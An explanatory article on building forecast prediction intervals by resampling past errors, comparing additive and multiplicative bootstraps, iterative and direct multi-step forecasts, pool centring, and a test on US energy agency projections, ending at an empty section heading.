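# Additive and Multiplicative Bootstrap Prediction Intervals in Iterative and Direct Multi-Step Forecasting

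## What is a prediction interval, and what does resampling past errors add?

A prediction interval is a range of values meant to contain a future outcome with a stated probability, such as 95%. Forecasters attach one to a point forecast, which is a single predicted value, to show how far off that value may be. One simple way to calculate the range is to collect the errors of past forecasts, draw from them at random many times, and apply each drawn error to the new forecast. The additive bootstrap adds the drawn errors to the forecast, while the multiplicative bootstrap records past errors as proportions and scales the forecast by them. The procedure also depends on whether the model forecasts a distant date one step at a time or in a single step.

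### The terms, with a sales forecast

A firm forecasts monthly sales of one product. At the end of June, it has sales figures through June, so June is the forecast origin, T, the last date whose data the forecast may use. The horizon, h, is one step for a July forecast and two for an August forecast. If the point forecast for July, ŷ, is 970 units and the outcome, y, is 1,010, the additive error is e = y − ŷ = 40 units. The ratio of outcome to forecast is u = y/ŷ, or about 1.04, so the relative error, u − 1, is about 4%. The log error, ln u, is nearly equal to the relative error when the error is small.

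Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, includes the forecast's origin and horizon in the notation for its error, because the error is hard to interpret without them. A forecast of July sales made in January is a different forecast from one made in June, and for nearly all methods the errors tend to grow with the horizon.

Chatfield illustrates the limits of a single-number forecast with a sales manager who asks for one "target" figure. The manager has to decide how much to make. Too much stock ties up money and too little loses sales, but a point forecast doesn't show how likely either is. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) lists higher-stakes decisions of the same kind, such as planning hospital capacity or balancing supply and demand on a power grid.

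The ends of a prediction interval are normally quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of a distribution lies, so July sales have a 10% chance of falling below their 10% quantile. An 80% interval usually runs from the 10% to the 90% quantile, and a 95% interval from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile.

To check intervals, forecasters compute coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside, and compare it with the stated probability. If the firm issues 80% intervals for 50 months and only 33 outcomes land inside, coverage is 66%, and the intervals were too narrow or in the wrong place. Coverage alone is not enough, because absurdly wide intervals would contain every outcome, so Randahl, Hjort and Williams (2026) also look at width in *pintervals*, a guide to a software package for building intervals.

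Each interval also applies to only one date. Chatfield warns that if a firm issues a 95% interval for every month of the coming year, the chance that at least one month falls outside its interval is much higher than 5%. If the misses were independent, the chance would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

People often confuse prediction intervals with confidence intervals, and some of the forecasting literature calls prediction intervals "confidence intervals". A confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the long-run mean of monthly sales, whereas a prediction interval is a range for a future observation, such as next month's sales. Suppose sales scatter around a constant mean with a standard deviation σ of 100 units, and the firm has 100 months of data. The average of those months has a standard error of σ/√100 = 10 units, so a 95% confidence interval for the mean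 extends about 20 units either side. However precisely the firm estimates the mean, next month's sales will still vary around it with a standard deviation of 100 units. The standard deviation of the forecast error is therefore σ√(1 + 1/100), or 100.5 units, and the 95% prediction interval extends about 197 units either side. Another thousand months of data would narrow the confidence interval to about 6 units either side, but the prediction interval only to about 196.

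### The normal-theory interval

The usual formula for a 95% prediction interval is

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} \pm 1.96\,\sigma_h,$$

where σ_h is the standard deviation of the forecast error at horizon h. The multiplier comes from the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. For an 80% interval the multiplier is 1.28. The textbook section *Prediction intervals* applies the formula to the Dow Jones stock index, using the naïve forecast, which just repeats the last observed value. That value was 3830 and the one-step errors had a standard deviation of 22, so the 95% interval for the next value was 3830 ± 1.96 × 22, or 3787 to 3873.

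To use the formula, a forecaster must know σ_h. For one step ahead, the spread of past one-step errors is a reasonable estimate. Further ahead, the errors of the intervening steps build up at a rate that depends on the method. For the naïve forecast, σ_h equals the one-step value times √h, provided the one-step errors are uncorrelated. Ten steps ahead, the Dow Jones interval runs from 3694 to 3966, about three times its one-step width.

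It is tempting to use the √h rule everywhere. Chatfield advises strongly against it, because the rule holds only for a random walk, a series that moves by a fresh random amount at each step. Exponential smoothing is a good counterexample. It forecasts with a weighted average of the latest observation and the previous forecast, and its error variance at horizon h is

$$\sigma_h^2 = \left[1 + (h-1)\alpha^2\right]\sigma^2,$$

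where α is the weight on the latest observation and σ is the one-step standard deviation. With α = 0.3 and a horizon of twelve months, σ_h comes to 1.41σ. The √h rule would give 3.46σ, and an interval almost two and a half times too wide. For other forecasts there is no ready formula at all. Chatfield's examples include large econometric models with many equations, and forecasts that someone has adjusted by judgement.

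The formula also assumes that the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, so the interval always extends equally far above and below the forecast. Real errors can be lopsided. Chatfield notes that this is especially common for annual economic series that cannot fall below zero and grow steadily, where an additive model's errors tend to have a long right tail. Outliers can fatten both tails. Some nonlinear models imply a distribution of future values with two peaks, for which a sensible forecast region might consist of two separate ranges.

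### Letting the errors supply the shape

The bootstrap avoids the need to assume the shape of a distribution. Efron (1979) introduced it in *Bootstrap Methods* for the general problem of finding how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another when the data's distribution is unknown. The method uses the observed sample in place of that distribution, giving each of the n observed values probability 1/n. The statistician draws n values from the sample with replacement, so that some values turn up more than once and others not at all, recalculates the estimate, and repeats the process many times. The spread of the recalculated estimates approximates how much the estimate would vary across new samples.

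Efron also applied the idea to regression, by resampling the fitted model's errors rather than the observations. Forecasters mostly use that version because data such as monthly sales are ordered and depend on one another, and shuffling the months would destroy the pattern the model is meant to capture. Forecasters hope that the errors left by a decent model are closer to independent.

To build an interval for a single forecast with the method Randahl and colleagues describe, a forecaster first collects past errors into an error pool. The forecaster then draws from the pool with replacement, a thousand times or more, and adds each drawn error to the point forecast. Each sum is a forecast sample, one simulated future value. The quantiles of the forecast samples are the ends of the interval.

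Suppose the firm's last ten one-step errors, sorted by size, were −60, −50, −40, −30, −20, −10, 10, 30, 60 and 110 units. Their mean is zero and their standard deviation is about 53.5. With a July forecast of 970, the normal-theory 80% interval is 970 ± 1.28 × 53.5, or roughly 902 to 1,038. Its lower end is below 910, the value implied by the largest recorded shortfall, because the single +110 error raises the standard deviation and widens the interval in both directions. If the firm instead draws from the ten errors with equal probability, about 80% of the forecast samples lie between 920 and 1,030. This interval is narrower and extends slightly further above the forecast than below it.

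Ten errors are far too few for serious use. Each tail outside a 95% interval has a probability of 2.5%, or one in forty, and a resampled one-step error can never be more extreme than the worst error in the pool. Resampling also changes little when the errors are roughly bell-shaped. For the Dow Jones forecast, the bootstrapped 95% interval was 3781 to 3871, within a few points of the normal-theory interval.

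Resampling does not require normally distributed errors, but its main assumption, as the textbook section states, is that "future errors will be similar to past errors". Randahl and colleagues put this more formally, requiring errors that are approximately independent and identically distributed and come from data representative of the future. If the firm's error pool dates from years when it had no competitor, and a rival launches in July, the pool does not represent the errors to expect after the launch. Drawing more samples from it would give a smoother distribution but would not correct this problem.

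### Which past errors?

The idea of building intervals from past forecast errors predates the bootstrap and goes back to Williams and Goodman (1971), who worked with monthly counts of business telephone lines in service. By Chatfield's account, they split the history in two, fitted a model to the first part, forecast the second part and recorded the errors. They then moved one observation from the second part to the first, refitted the model and forecast again, repeating this through the data. The errors looked more like a gamma distribution, which is skewed with a long right tail, than a normal one. Williams and Goodman used the quantiles of the recorded errors to set the interval around the new forecast, without fitting a distribution to them, and the results were promising. Their method involved no random drawing, which is unnecessary for a single forecast with a good pool of errors.

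The method then went largely unused. Gardner (1988) wrote that it was so tedious that nobody seemed to have reported an application since 1971. Ten years later, Chatfield blamed the computers of the early 1970s, which could not handle so much refitting. Resampling also cost money, and Efron estimated that a thousand bootstrap replications of one small classification problem would cost $4.00 on Stanford's computer.

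Williams and Goodman collected out-of-sample errors, meaning errors on data that the model had not seen when it made the forecast. A residual is an error on data used to fit the model. Both are outcome minus prediction, so they are easy to confuse, and many bootstrap recipes, including the textbook's, draw from residuals because every fitted model produces them. But fitting a model usually means choosing its coefficients to make the residuals small, so errors on new data tend to be larger. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* found this pattern in the 1,001 series of the M-Competition, a large forecasting contest. Outcomes fell outside the intervals about as often as they should on the fitted data, but much more often in real forecasting. Randahl and colleagues therefore insist on using out-of-sample predictions for the error pool.

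### Iterative and direct forecasts

Iterative forecasting applies a one-step model repeatedly, using each forecast as an input to the next. It is also called iterated or recursive forecasting, and *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) uses the term recursive. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-step example that suits the sales case. The model predicts next month's sales as b₁ times this month's plus b₂ times last month's, with b₁ = 0.7 and b₂ = 0.3. The firm sold 900 units in May and 1,000 in June, so the July forecast is 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 900 = 970. The August forecast needs July's sales, which are not yet known at the end of June, so the forecaster uses the July forecast instead and gets 0.7 × 970 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 979.

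Direct forecasting uses a separate model for each horizon. For August, the firm uses its sales history to fit a model that predicts sales two months ahead from the latest two months. This model has its own coefficients, c₁ and c₂. If these are 0.75 and 0.24, the August forecast is 0.75 × 1,000 + 0.24 × 900 = 966. The calculation does not use a figure for July. Forecasting all twelve months of the coming year requires twelve such models.

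The two August forecasts are closer relatives than they look. Written out in full, the iterative one is

$$\hat{y}_{T+2} = (b_1^2 + b_2)\,y_T + b_1 b_2\,y_{T-1},$$

or 0.79 times June plus 0.21 times May, which has exactly the form of the direct model. Green and colleagues prove that for this linear model some choice of b₁ and b₂ will reproduce any c₁ and c₂ whatever. The forecasts differ because the forecaster chose one pair of coefficients to do well a month ahead and the other to do well two months ahead. In theory, according to *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, iterating makes more efficient use of the data if the one-step model is correctly specified, and direct forecasts hold up better if it is not.

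For resampling, the practical difference between the iterative and direct models is the number of errors drawn. To simulate August sales with the iterative model, the firm adds one drawn error to the July forecast, feeds the simulated July figure back into the model, and adds a second drawn error to the resulting August forecast. *Bootstrapped prediction interval estimation*, in Victoria's Economic Bulletin, explains that the direct model needs only one draw.

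## How do the additive and the multiplicative bootstrap form forecast samples?

For a single horizon, the bootstrap starts from past forecasts made the same number of steps ahead, together with their outcomes. An interval for two months ahead needs errors from earlier two-month forecasts, because one-month errors tend to be smaller. *Forecasting mortality rates with functional signatures* (2024), for example, compares each observed value with the forecast made h steps before it, then resamples those differences around the new h-step forecast.

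A forecaster who has no archive of old forecasts can rerun the model on past data. *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited* (Lee and Scholtes, 2014) applies the model to a sequence of fixed-length windows. *Robust Nonparametric Distribution Forecast with Backtest-based Bootstrap and Adaptive Residual Selection* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the training data grow and refits the model each time, much as Williams and Goodman did. Each round of training yields errors at many horizons, and a forecaster interested in one horizon can keep only the errors at that horizon.

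Suppose the record holds five pairs:

| Past forecast ŷ | Outcome y | Error y − ŷ | Ratio y/ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 | −4 | 0.92 |
| 80 | 84 | 4 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 120 | 132 | 12 | 1.10 |
| 150 | 135 | −15 | 0.90 |

The additive bootstrap uses the third column and the multiplicative bootstrap uses the fourth. The procedures otherwise differ in one operation. An asterisk marks a value drawn from the pool, and B is the number of draws.

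| Step | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|
| Build the error pool | e = y − ŷ for each past pair | u = y/ŷ for each past pair |
| Draw B times with replacement | e* | u* |
| Combine with the new forecast | ŷ + e* | ŷ × u* |
| Sort the B samples and read off the quantiles | ends of the interval | ends of the interval |

Wang and colleagues write the multiplicative sample as ŷ(1 + r), where r is the past error divided by the past forecast. Since r equals u − 1, this formula gives the same samples as ŷu.

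### The five pairs at work

Each past pair gives one possible sample for a new forecast. The table lists these samples for a new forecast of 300, which is larger than any in the record, and for one of 10, which is smaller than any.

| Pair drawn | Additive, ŷ = 300 | Multiplicative, ŷ = 300 | Additive, ŷ = 10 | Multiplicative, ŷ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 → 46 | 296 | 276 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 80 → 84 | 304 | 315 | 14 | 10.5 |
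| 100 → 100 | 300 | 300 | 10 | 10 |
| 120 → 132 | 312 | 330 | 22 | 11 |
| 150 → 135 | 285 | 270 | −5 | 9 |

The additive samples always span 27 units. They run from 285 to 312 for a forecast of 300, and from −5 to 22 for a forecast of 10, though negative values are impossible if the units are sales. The multiplicative samples always span 20% of the forecast, so they run from 270 to 330 for a forecast of 300 and from 9 to 11 for a forecast of 10. For a forecast of 135, which is within the range of the record, the two spans are equal and the samples nearly coincide, with additive samples from 120 to 147 and multiplicative samples from 121.5 to 148.5. The choice of method therefore matters most when the new forecast is far from the old ones, and the right choice depends on whether errors grow in proportion to the forecast.

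The two methods also differ in how large they make past errors relative to each other. On the additive scale, the shortfall of 15 on a forecast of 150 is almost four times as large as the shortfall of 4 on a forecast of 50. As ratios of actual value to forecast, the two errors are nearly the same, at 0.90 and 0.92.

The last step is to take quantiles of the samples. In 1,000 draws from a pool of five values, each value turns up about 200 times. For the forecast of 300, the 80% additive interval runs from the 100th smallest sample, 285, to the 900th, 312. The 80% multiplicative interval is 270 to 330. The 95% intervals would have the same ends, because the pool contains no more extreme values. The 50% interval, from the 250th sample to the 750th, is 296 to 304 for the additive method and 276 to 315 for the multiplicative one.

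With so few errors, the interval also depends on how quantiles are defined. In *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026) take quantiles of the errors directly instead of drawing from them, and interpolate between neighbouring values. For the five errors, this puts the 10% quantile at −10.6, two-fifths of the way from −15 to −4, and the 90% quantile at 8.8. The 80% interval becomes 289.4 to 308.8, about a quarter narrower than the one from the draws. With several hundred errors, neighbouring values usually lie close together and the difference is negligible.

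Some methods discard the signs of the errors. The software that Randahl and colleagues describe can draw from the absolute errors, here 0, 4, 4, 12 and 15, and give each draw a random sign. A past shortfall of 15 can produce a sample of 285 or 315. This makes better use of a small pool if positive and negative errors are alike, but it removes any skew.

Zaborowski and colleagues make the same distinction between two methods that involve no random draws. Historical simulation, a name from financial risk management, uses signed errors. Conformal prediction, from machine learning, typically uses absolute errors and produces an interval centered on the forecast. That interval can have the right overall coverage even if the errors are skewed, but most of the misses might fall on one side. The forecaster must therefore assume symmetry to treat its ends as the 10% and 90% quantiles.

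### Scaling is adding on the log scale

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If a multiplicative sample is y* = ŷ × u*, then

$$\ln y^* = \ln \hat{y} + \ln u^*.$$

The multiplicative bootstrap is therefore the additive bootstrap with logs in place of the original values. For the forecast of 300 and the ratio 0.90, the logs sum to 5.7038 − 0.1054 = 5.5984, and exponentiating gives 270, the sample in the table.

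Duerst and Schöley (2024), in *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths*, use the log form for weekly deaths in 23 countries. They record ln(y/ŷ) for past forecasts, estimate how these log errors vary, and convert each quantile back into deaths with

$$Q_p(y) = \hat{y} \times \exp\big(Q_p(\ln u)\big),$$

where Q_p is the quantile at probability p. If 95% of past outcomes were no more than 1.5 times their forecasts, the 95% quantile for a week with a forecast of 20,000 deaths is 30,000. Duerst and Schöley chose log ratios because they depend less on the size of the numbers and have a less lopsided distribution than raw errors. Their preferred version fits a skewed relative of the normal curve to the log errors instead of resampling them, but the conversion back to deaths is the same.

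An interval that is symmetric in logs is asymmetric in the original units. For a forecast of 300, log errors of −0.5 and +0.5 give endpoints of about 182 and 495, which are 118 units below and 195 units above the forecast. The lower endpoint is always above zero. The log form requires positive outcomes and forecasts. If an outcome is zero, its ratio to the forecast is zero, which can be used directly but has no logarithm. If a past forecast is zero, the ratio is undefined.

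Quantiles remain correct when converted back from logs because the logarithm preserves order. The sample that is larger than 90% of the others in logs is still larger than 90% of them in the original units. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Vector AutoRegressive To Anything (VARTA) model* (2025), which covers forecasting several transformed series together, states more generally that reversing any order-preserving transformation preserves quantiles, including the median, but preserves the mean only if the transformation is linear.

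The difference can be large. Suppose outcomes are equally likely to be half or twice the forecast. The two log errors, about −0.69 and +0.69, average zero, so the forecast looks unbiased in logs. But for a forecast of 300, the samples are 150 and 600, with a mean of 375. A firm that needs the expected total, for example to set a budget, would have to raise its forecast by 25%.

One correction for the mean is optimal if the errors are normal. According to the VARTA paper, Bårdsen and Lütkepohl (2011) found that this correction gives worse forecasts than the plain conversion when the forecaster has to choose a model and estimate its coefficients. The interval needs no such correction because its ends are quantiles.

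### Centring the pool

The errors in a pool rarely average exactly zero. The five errors here have a mean of −0.6 and a median of 0, so the additive samples for a forecast of 300 have a mean of 299.4 and a median of 300. Centring removes such an offset. For the additive method, the forecaster subtracts the mean or median error from every error in the pool, and for the multiplicative method, divides every ratio by the mean or median ratio.

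Subtracting the mean error of −0.6 raises every additive sample by 0.6, so their mean becomes 300 and their median 300.6. Dividing by the mean ratio of 0.994 changes the range of the multiplicative samples from 270–330 to about 272–332 and makes their mean 300. Median centring changes nothing in this example because the median error is already 0 and the median ratio is 1.

The effect is much bigger with a biased forecaster. Suppose that every outcome in the record had been 20 units higher, making the errors 16, 24, 20, 32 and 5. Without centring, the additive samples for a forecast of 300 would run from 305 to 332, and the point forecast would lie outside the interval. Subtracting the median error of 20 restores the range of 285 to 312. If every outcome had instead been 20% higher, the multiplicative samples would run from 324 to 396, and dividing by the median ratio of 1.2 would bring them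 back to 270 to 330. Additive centring only moves the interval, but multiplicative centring also changes its width, here from 72 units to 60.

Neither kind of centring makes a skewed pool symmetric. *Lead-Time Simple Exponential Smoothing as a Configurable, Uncertainty-Aware Framework for Adaptive Radiotherapy* (2026) resamples centred residuals because their mean is zero, as the model assumes, and the forecast distribution can still have one tail longer than the other.

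Whether to use the mean or the median depends partly on what the point forecast represents. A model fitted by minimising squared errors estimates the mean outcome, and one fitted by minimising absolute errors estimates the median. The median is also less sensitive to a single extreme error. If the last outcome in the record had been 35 instead of 135, the mean error would drop from −0.6 to −20.6, while the median would stay at 0. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) centre on the median because many of their error distributions are skewed.

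Centring can also follow a rescaling of the residuals. *Analyzing Taiwanese traffic patterns on consecutive holidays through forecast reconciliation* (2023), which forecasts hourly vehicle counts, first divides each residual by √(1 − leverage). Leverage measures how strongly an observation pulls the fitted model towards itself, and a strong pull makes its residual misleadingly small. With a leverage of 0.19, for example, a residual of 9 becomes 9/0.9 = 10. Residuals from an ordinary regression with a constant term average zero, but the rescaled residuals may not, so the procedure subtracts their mean before drawing from them.

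### Should a forecaster remove the bias?

An uncentred pool corrects the forecast for past bias. If forecasts have been 20 units too low and will continue to be, the samples should be centred 20 units above the new forecast, and centring the pool would remove this correction. But if the bias was temporary, the uncentred pool places the new interval 20 units too high.

Wang and colleagues found that leaving the bias in the errors improved point forecasts. They forecast daily sales of 76 products with four models, drew samples using uncentred out-of-sample errors, and used the middle of the samples as a new point forecast. With the multiplicative method, this reduced the average percentage error of all four models by 5% to 32%. With the additive method, the error fell by 10% to 21% for three models and rose by 1.5% for the fourth, a neural network. One explanation they offer is that the models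 had systematic biases, which the samples corrected. Samples built from residuals on the training data made all four models' forecasts slightly worse. This fits the explanation, because those residuals contain little of the bias that appears on new data.

Kaack and colleagues got the opposite result with the US Energy Information Administration's yearly projections of 18 quantities, such as oil prices and electricity sales. They collected errors from projections up to 2002 and tested the intervals on later editions, through 2014. For 16 of the 18 quantities, the agency's projection was more accurate than one shifted by the median past error. Centred distributions also scored better on a measure that combines the accuracy and narrowness of the whole forecast distribution. The uncentred pool was the best of four methods for only two quantities, coal production and residential energy use. The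 centred pool was best for four, and normal curves centred on the projection were best for the other twelve. The test was small, with at most eleven editions per horizon.

The two results are compatible. Wang and colleagues repeatedly retrained the same kind of model, so any flaw would tend to recur. The energy agency revised its models over the years while technology and regulation changed, and its coal price forecasts were too high for a long period, then too low. A forecaster can check which situation applies by testing whether correcting for the median error from the first half of the record improves the forecasts in the second half.

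### Undoing the error as it was defined

The forecaster calculates each past error by comparing an outcome with its forecast. To form a sample, the forecaster must invert exactly that calculation, applying the past error to a new forecast. This is easy to get wrong because people define percentage errors in several ways.

Kaack and colleagues define the relative error as ε = (ŷ − y)/y. The sign is the reverse of the one used so far, and the denominator is the outcome, not the forecast. Solving for y gives

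$$y = \frac{\hat{y}}{1 + \varepsilon}.$$

If a past forecast was 100 and the outcome was 50, the error is (100 − 50)/50 = 1, or 100%. Applied to a new forecast of 100, the formula gives the correct value, 100/(1 + 1) = 50. Subtracting 100% of the forecast would incorrectly give 0.

The mistake is less visible when errors are small. In the five-pair record, the forecast of 150 and outcome of 135 give ε = 15/135, or about 0.111. For a new forecast of 300, the correct sample is 300/1.111 = 270, the same as with the ratio 0.90, while subtracting 11.1% gives 266.7. The incorrect sample ŷ(1 − ε) can never exceed the correct one, ŷ/(1 + ε), because (1 − ε)(1 + ε) = 1 − ε², which is at most 1. It is also too low when the past outcome was above the forecast. For example, a forecast of 100 and an outcome of 200 give ε = −0.5, so for another forecast of 100 the incorrect sample is 150 instead of 200.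 The whole interval therefore moves down, and its lower end can fall below zero even though every past outcome was positive.

Wang and colleagues allow a similar mismatch. They let the user divide the past error by either the forecast or the outcome, and treat the choice as a setting to tune, but give only one formula for the samples, ŷ(1 + r). Applied to the original forecast, this formula recovers the outcome only if the error was divided by the forecast. If it was divided by the outcome, the correct formula is ŷ/(1 − r). For example, a forecast of 100 and an outcome of 50 then give r = −1, and their formula returns 0 instead of 50. Also, r is below 1 when forecasts and outcomes are positive, so no sample can reach twice the new forecast, even if past outcomes were five times their forecasts. Tuning might still select this version because it gives good coverage on some data set, but its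 samples are no longer the new forecast scaled by past ratios.

If the pool contains errors defined as forecast minus outcome, the forecaster must subtract the drawn errors from the new forecast. Adding them to the forecast of 300 gives samples from 288 to 315, the mirror image of the correct range, 285 to 312. The log error of Kaack and colleagues, ε = ln(ŷ/y), also needs a minus sign when it is converted back to an outcome, y = ŷe^(−ε). Under both definitions, a higher error means a lower outcome relative to the forecast, so the upper quantile of the errors sets the lower end of the interval.

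Centring can make an otherwise correct inverse fail. Suppose the median of ε is 0.5, because forecasts were typically 50% above the outcome, and one past forecast of 40 had an outcome of 100, so its ε is −0.6. Subtracting the median gives −1.1, so the sample for a forecast of 300 is 300/(1 − 1.1), or −3,000. If the centred error were exactly −1, the formula would divide by zero.

Kaack and colleagues avoid this for prices, where some median errors are large, by centring the log errors instead. In logs, the same pair gives 300 × 1.5/0.4 = 1,125, which is high but possible. Subtracting the median log error is the same as dividing each ratio by the median ratio. Both ratios are positive, so the result can't be negative.

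Before centring the errors, a forecaster can check the definitions by applying each past error to the forecast it came from, which should give the actual outcome. For a forecast of 50 and an outcome of 46, the additive calculation is 50 − 4 = 46 and the multiplicative one is 50 × 0.92 = 46.

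## When should errors be added, and when should the forecast be scaled?

The choice depends on whether errors grow with the forecast. If a firm's forecasts miss by about 20 units whether the forecast is 100 or 1,000, past errors should be added to the forecast. If the miss grows from about 20 units to about 200 over that range, the forecast should be scaled.

To check, the forecaster can regress ln|e| on ln ŷ, which means fitting a straight line to the logs of the error sizes plotted against the logs of the forecasts. Suppose each error has the form e = ŷ^b z, where z is a random number whose distribution does not depend on the forecast. Then

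$$\ln|e| = b\,\ln\hat{y} + \ln|z|,$$

and the slope of the line estimates b. A slope near 0 favours adding. A slope near 1 favours scaling, because z is then e/ŷ, the relative error.

The slope b can also fall between 0 and 1. Suppose the typical error is 10 on forecasts of about 100 and 20 on forecasts of about 400. The error doubles when the forecast quadruples, so b is ln 2/ln 4, or 0.5. The forecaster can then fill the pool with values of z = e/ŷ^b and form samples as ŷ + ŷ^b z*. The typical size of z is 1 at both levels (10/√100 and 20/√400), so a new forecast of 1,600 gets a typical error of √1,600 = 40. Adding the old errors would give 10 or 20, and scaling by the old percentages would give 160 or 80.

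The check needs a lot of data. One of the five pairs used earlier has to be dropped because its error is zero, which has no logarithm. The other four give a slope of 1.33, which seems to favour scaling, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 3.1. A few forecasts that happen to be nearly exact can also distort the slope, because on a log scale an error of 0.01 is as far below 1 as an error of 100 is above it. A cruder but more robust check is to sort the pairs by forecast, split them into a few groups and compare the median error size in each.

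A constant bias adds the same amount to errors at every level, which flattens the slope, so the forecaster should subtract it before taking logs. The errors should also all come from the same horizon. In a growing series, long-range forecasts tend to be higher and less accurate than short-range ones, so mixing horizons can produce a steep slope even if errors at each horizon do not depend on the level.

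### Where scaling fails

Ratios make sense only if zero on the scale means none of the quantity, which is not true of temperatures in Celsius. If a past forecast was 10°C and the outcome was 12°C, the ratio is 1.2, and multiplying a new forecast of 20°C by it gives a sample of 24°C. In Fahrenheit, the same past forecast and outcome are 50°F and 53.6°F, the ratio is 1.072, and the sample is equivalent to 22.7°C. Adding the error instead gives 22°C whichever unit is used.

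Ratios are also useless for growth rates, which can be close to zero or negative. The *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) reviews the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA's) own projections. The 2009 *Annual Energy Outlook* projected that the US economy would grow by an average of 0.22% a year from 2008 to 2010, but it grew by 0.05%. The projection was off by less than 0.2 percentage points, yet it was more than four times the actual rate. In its summary, EIA compares projected and actual economic growth in percentage points and uses percentages for everything else.

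Percentage errors are not meaningful for net imports, because the outcomes passed through zero as the United States turned from a net importer into a net exporter. The agency's projections differed from the outcomes by an average of 487.5% for petroleum net imports and 284.9% for natural gas net imports, compared with 9.2% for total energy consumption.

These percentages cannot produce a sensible interval. One year after the first projection year, the relative errors for petroleum net imports have a standard deviation of 1.17. EIA calculates relative error as the forecast minus the outcome, divided by the outcome, so each simulated outcome is ŷ/(1 + ε). An error one standard deviation below zero therefore turns a forecast of 5 million barrels a day into 5/(1 − 1.17), or net exports of about 29 million barrels a day. The standard deviation is also unstable. In EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook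 (AEO) Retrospective Review* (2020), it was 29.3 at the same horizon, 25 times as large, probably mostly because of a few near-zero outcomes that were later revised. Using errors in barrels a day would avoid the problem.

### Where adding fails

Adding errors to the forecast can produce impossible negative values, such as the sample of −5 sales in the earlier example. It also gives intervals that are too narrow when the errors have grown along with the series.

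Oil prices show how large this effect can be. In every year from 1993 to 2003, EIA's past projections missed the price of imported crude by an average of less than $6 a barrel. In 2011 and 2012, when oil cost about $100, the average miss was about $46. Part of the increase came from longer horizons, because the later averages include projections made many years earlier. Even so, a pool of dollar errors collected by 2003 would have contained no error close to $46.

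Scaling the forecast would have helped, but it could not make up for a pool of past errors that contained no underestimate as large as those for 2011. Through 2003, the worst underestimate was 47% below the outcome, so the outcome was about 1.9 times the forecast. The 1996 to 2005 editions put the 2011 price 67% to 73% too low, so the outcome was at least three times the forecast.

### A multiplicative model can have additive errors

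Matching the form of the errors to the form of the model can be a mistake, as Holt-Winters forecasting shows. This version of exponential smoothing tracks a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern. Its multiplicative variant multiplies the level and trend by a seasonal factor. With a level of 1,000, no trend, and factors of 1.5 for December and 0.6 for February, the forecasts are 1,500 and 600.

*Prediction intervals for multiplicative Holt-Winters* (Chatfield and Yar, 1991) gives a procedure for calculating these intervals but no precise rules for choosing the error variance. *Forecasting Models and Prediction Intervals for the Multiplicative Holt-winters Method* (Koehler, Snyder and Ord, 2017) presents a class of models that all lead to the same Holt-Winters point forecasts. The models' intervals differ because the error variance can be constant or can depend on the trend, the seasonality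 or both.

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 80 units in every month. With normal errors, the 95% interval extends 157 units either side of the forecast in both December and February. If the standard deviation is instead 8% of the forecast, the interval extends 235 units either side in December and 94 in February. The point forecasts are the same in both cases, so we can tell which interval is right only by looking at past errors.

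### The test on US energy projections

Kaack and colleagues used the energy agency's yearly projections for one of the more thorough tests of intervals built from past errors. They used relative errors for 11 physical quantities, such as coal production and electricity sales, and log errors for seven price series. Relative errors let them compare different quantities and ignore changes in the value of the dollar. Both are good reasons, but neither depends on whether errors grow with the forecast.

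Besides the centred and uncentred pools, they tested two normal curves. The standard deviation of the first came from past forecast errors, and that of the second came from past changes in the quantity itself (changes over five years for a five-year horizon). The second method is useful when the forecasting record is short.

The tests left out the 2009 edition, because the agency had updated its main projection but not its alternative scenarios. Kaack and colleagues scored the methods with the continuous ranked probability score, which for one outcome y is

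$$\mathrm{CRPS} = E|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|,$$

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution and E is the average. Lower is better. If the forecast gives equal chances to 90 and 110 and the outcome is 100, the score is 10 − 5 = 5. A wider forecast of 50 or 150 scores 25, and a misplaced one of 110 or 130 scores 15.

The scores, averaged over horizons of two to nine years, gave these results:

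| Source of the spread | Shape | Centre | Quantities for which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past forecast errors | As recorded | Median past error | 2 |
| Past forecast errors | As recorded | The projection | 4 |
| Past forecast errors | Normal | The projection | 9 |
| Past changes in the quantity | Normal | The projection | 3 |

For 11 of the 18 quantities, the best method beat the runner-up by less than 3%, and leaving out the outcomes for 2015 changed which method was best for three natural gas series. The normal curves may have done well partly because there were at most about thirty errors for each horizon. With so few, the recorded errors estimate the tails only roughly, whereas fitting a normal curve requires only a standard deviation.

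The test concerned the shape and centre of the distribution and did not compare additive with multiplicative errors. Kaack and colleagues note that forecasters could also use errors in the original units, but did not test this. Relative and log errors both express the ratio of forecast to outcome, so they give different samples only if the forecaster centres the pool of errors or fits a normal curve to it.

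Logs suited the prices because they made most of the price errors look more normal. For production and consumption, logs made little difference or made the errors less normal. For the natural gas price eight years ahead, the log errors have a standard deviation of 0.762, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 4.5 times the projection. For electricity sales at the same horizon, the relative errors have a standard deviation of 0.068, and the interval runs from 0.88 to 1.15 times the projection.

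The agency's own scenarios gave a much narrower range. On average, only about 14% of outcomes fell between its lowest and highest scenarios, so a reader who used the range as a prediction interval would be badly misled. This is not a failure by the agency's own standard, because it does not attach a probability to the range and each scenario usually changes only one or a few assumptions. For every quantity, the best of the four methods scored significantly better than the scenarios. The test probably overstated the significance, though, because it treated the yearly scores as independent, while long-range errors in neighbouring editions tend to move together.

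### What the agency publishes

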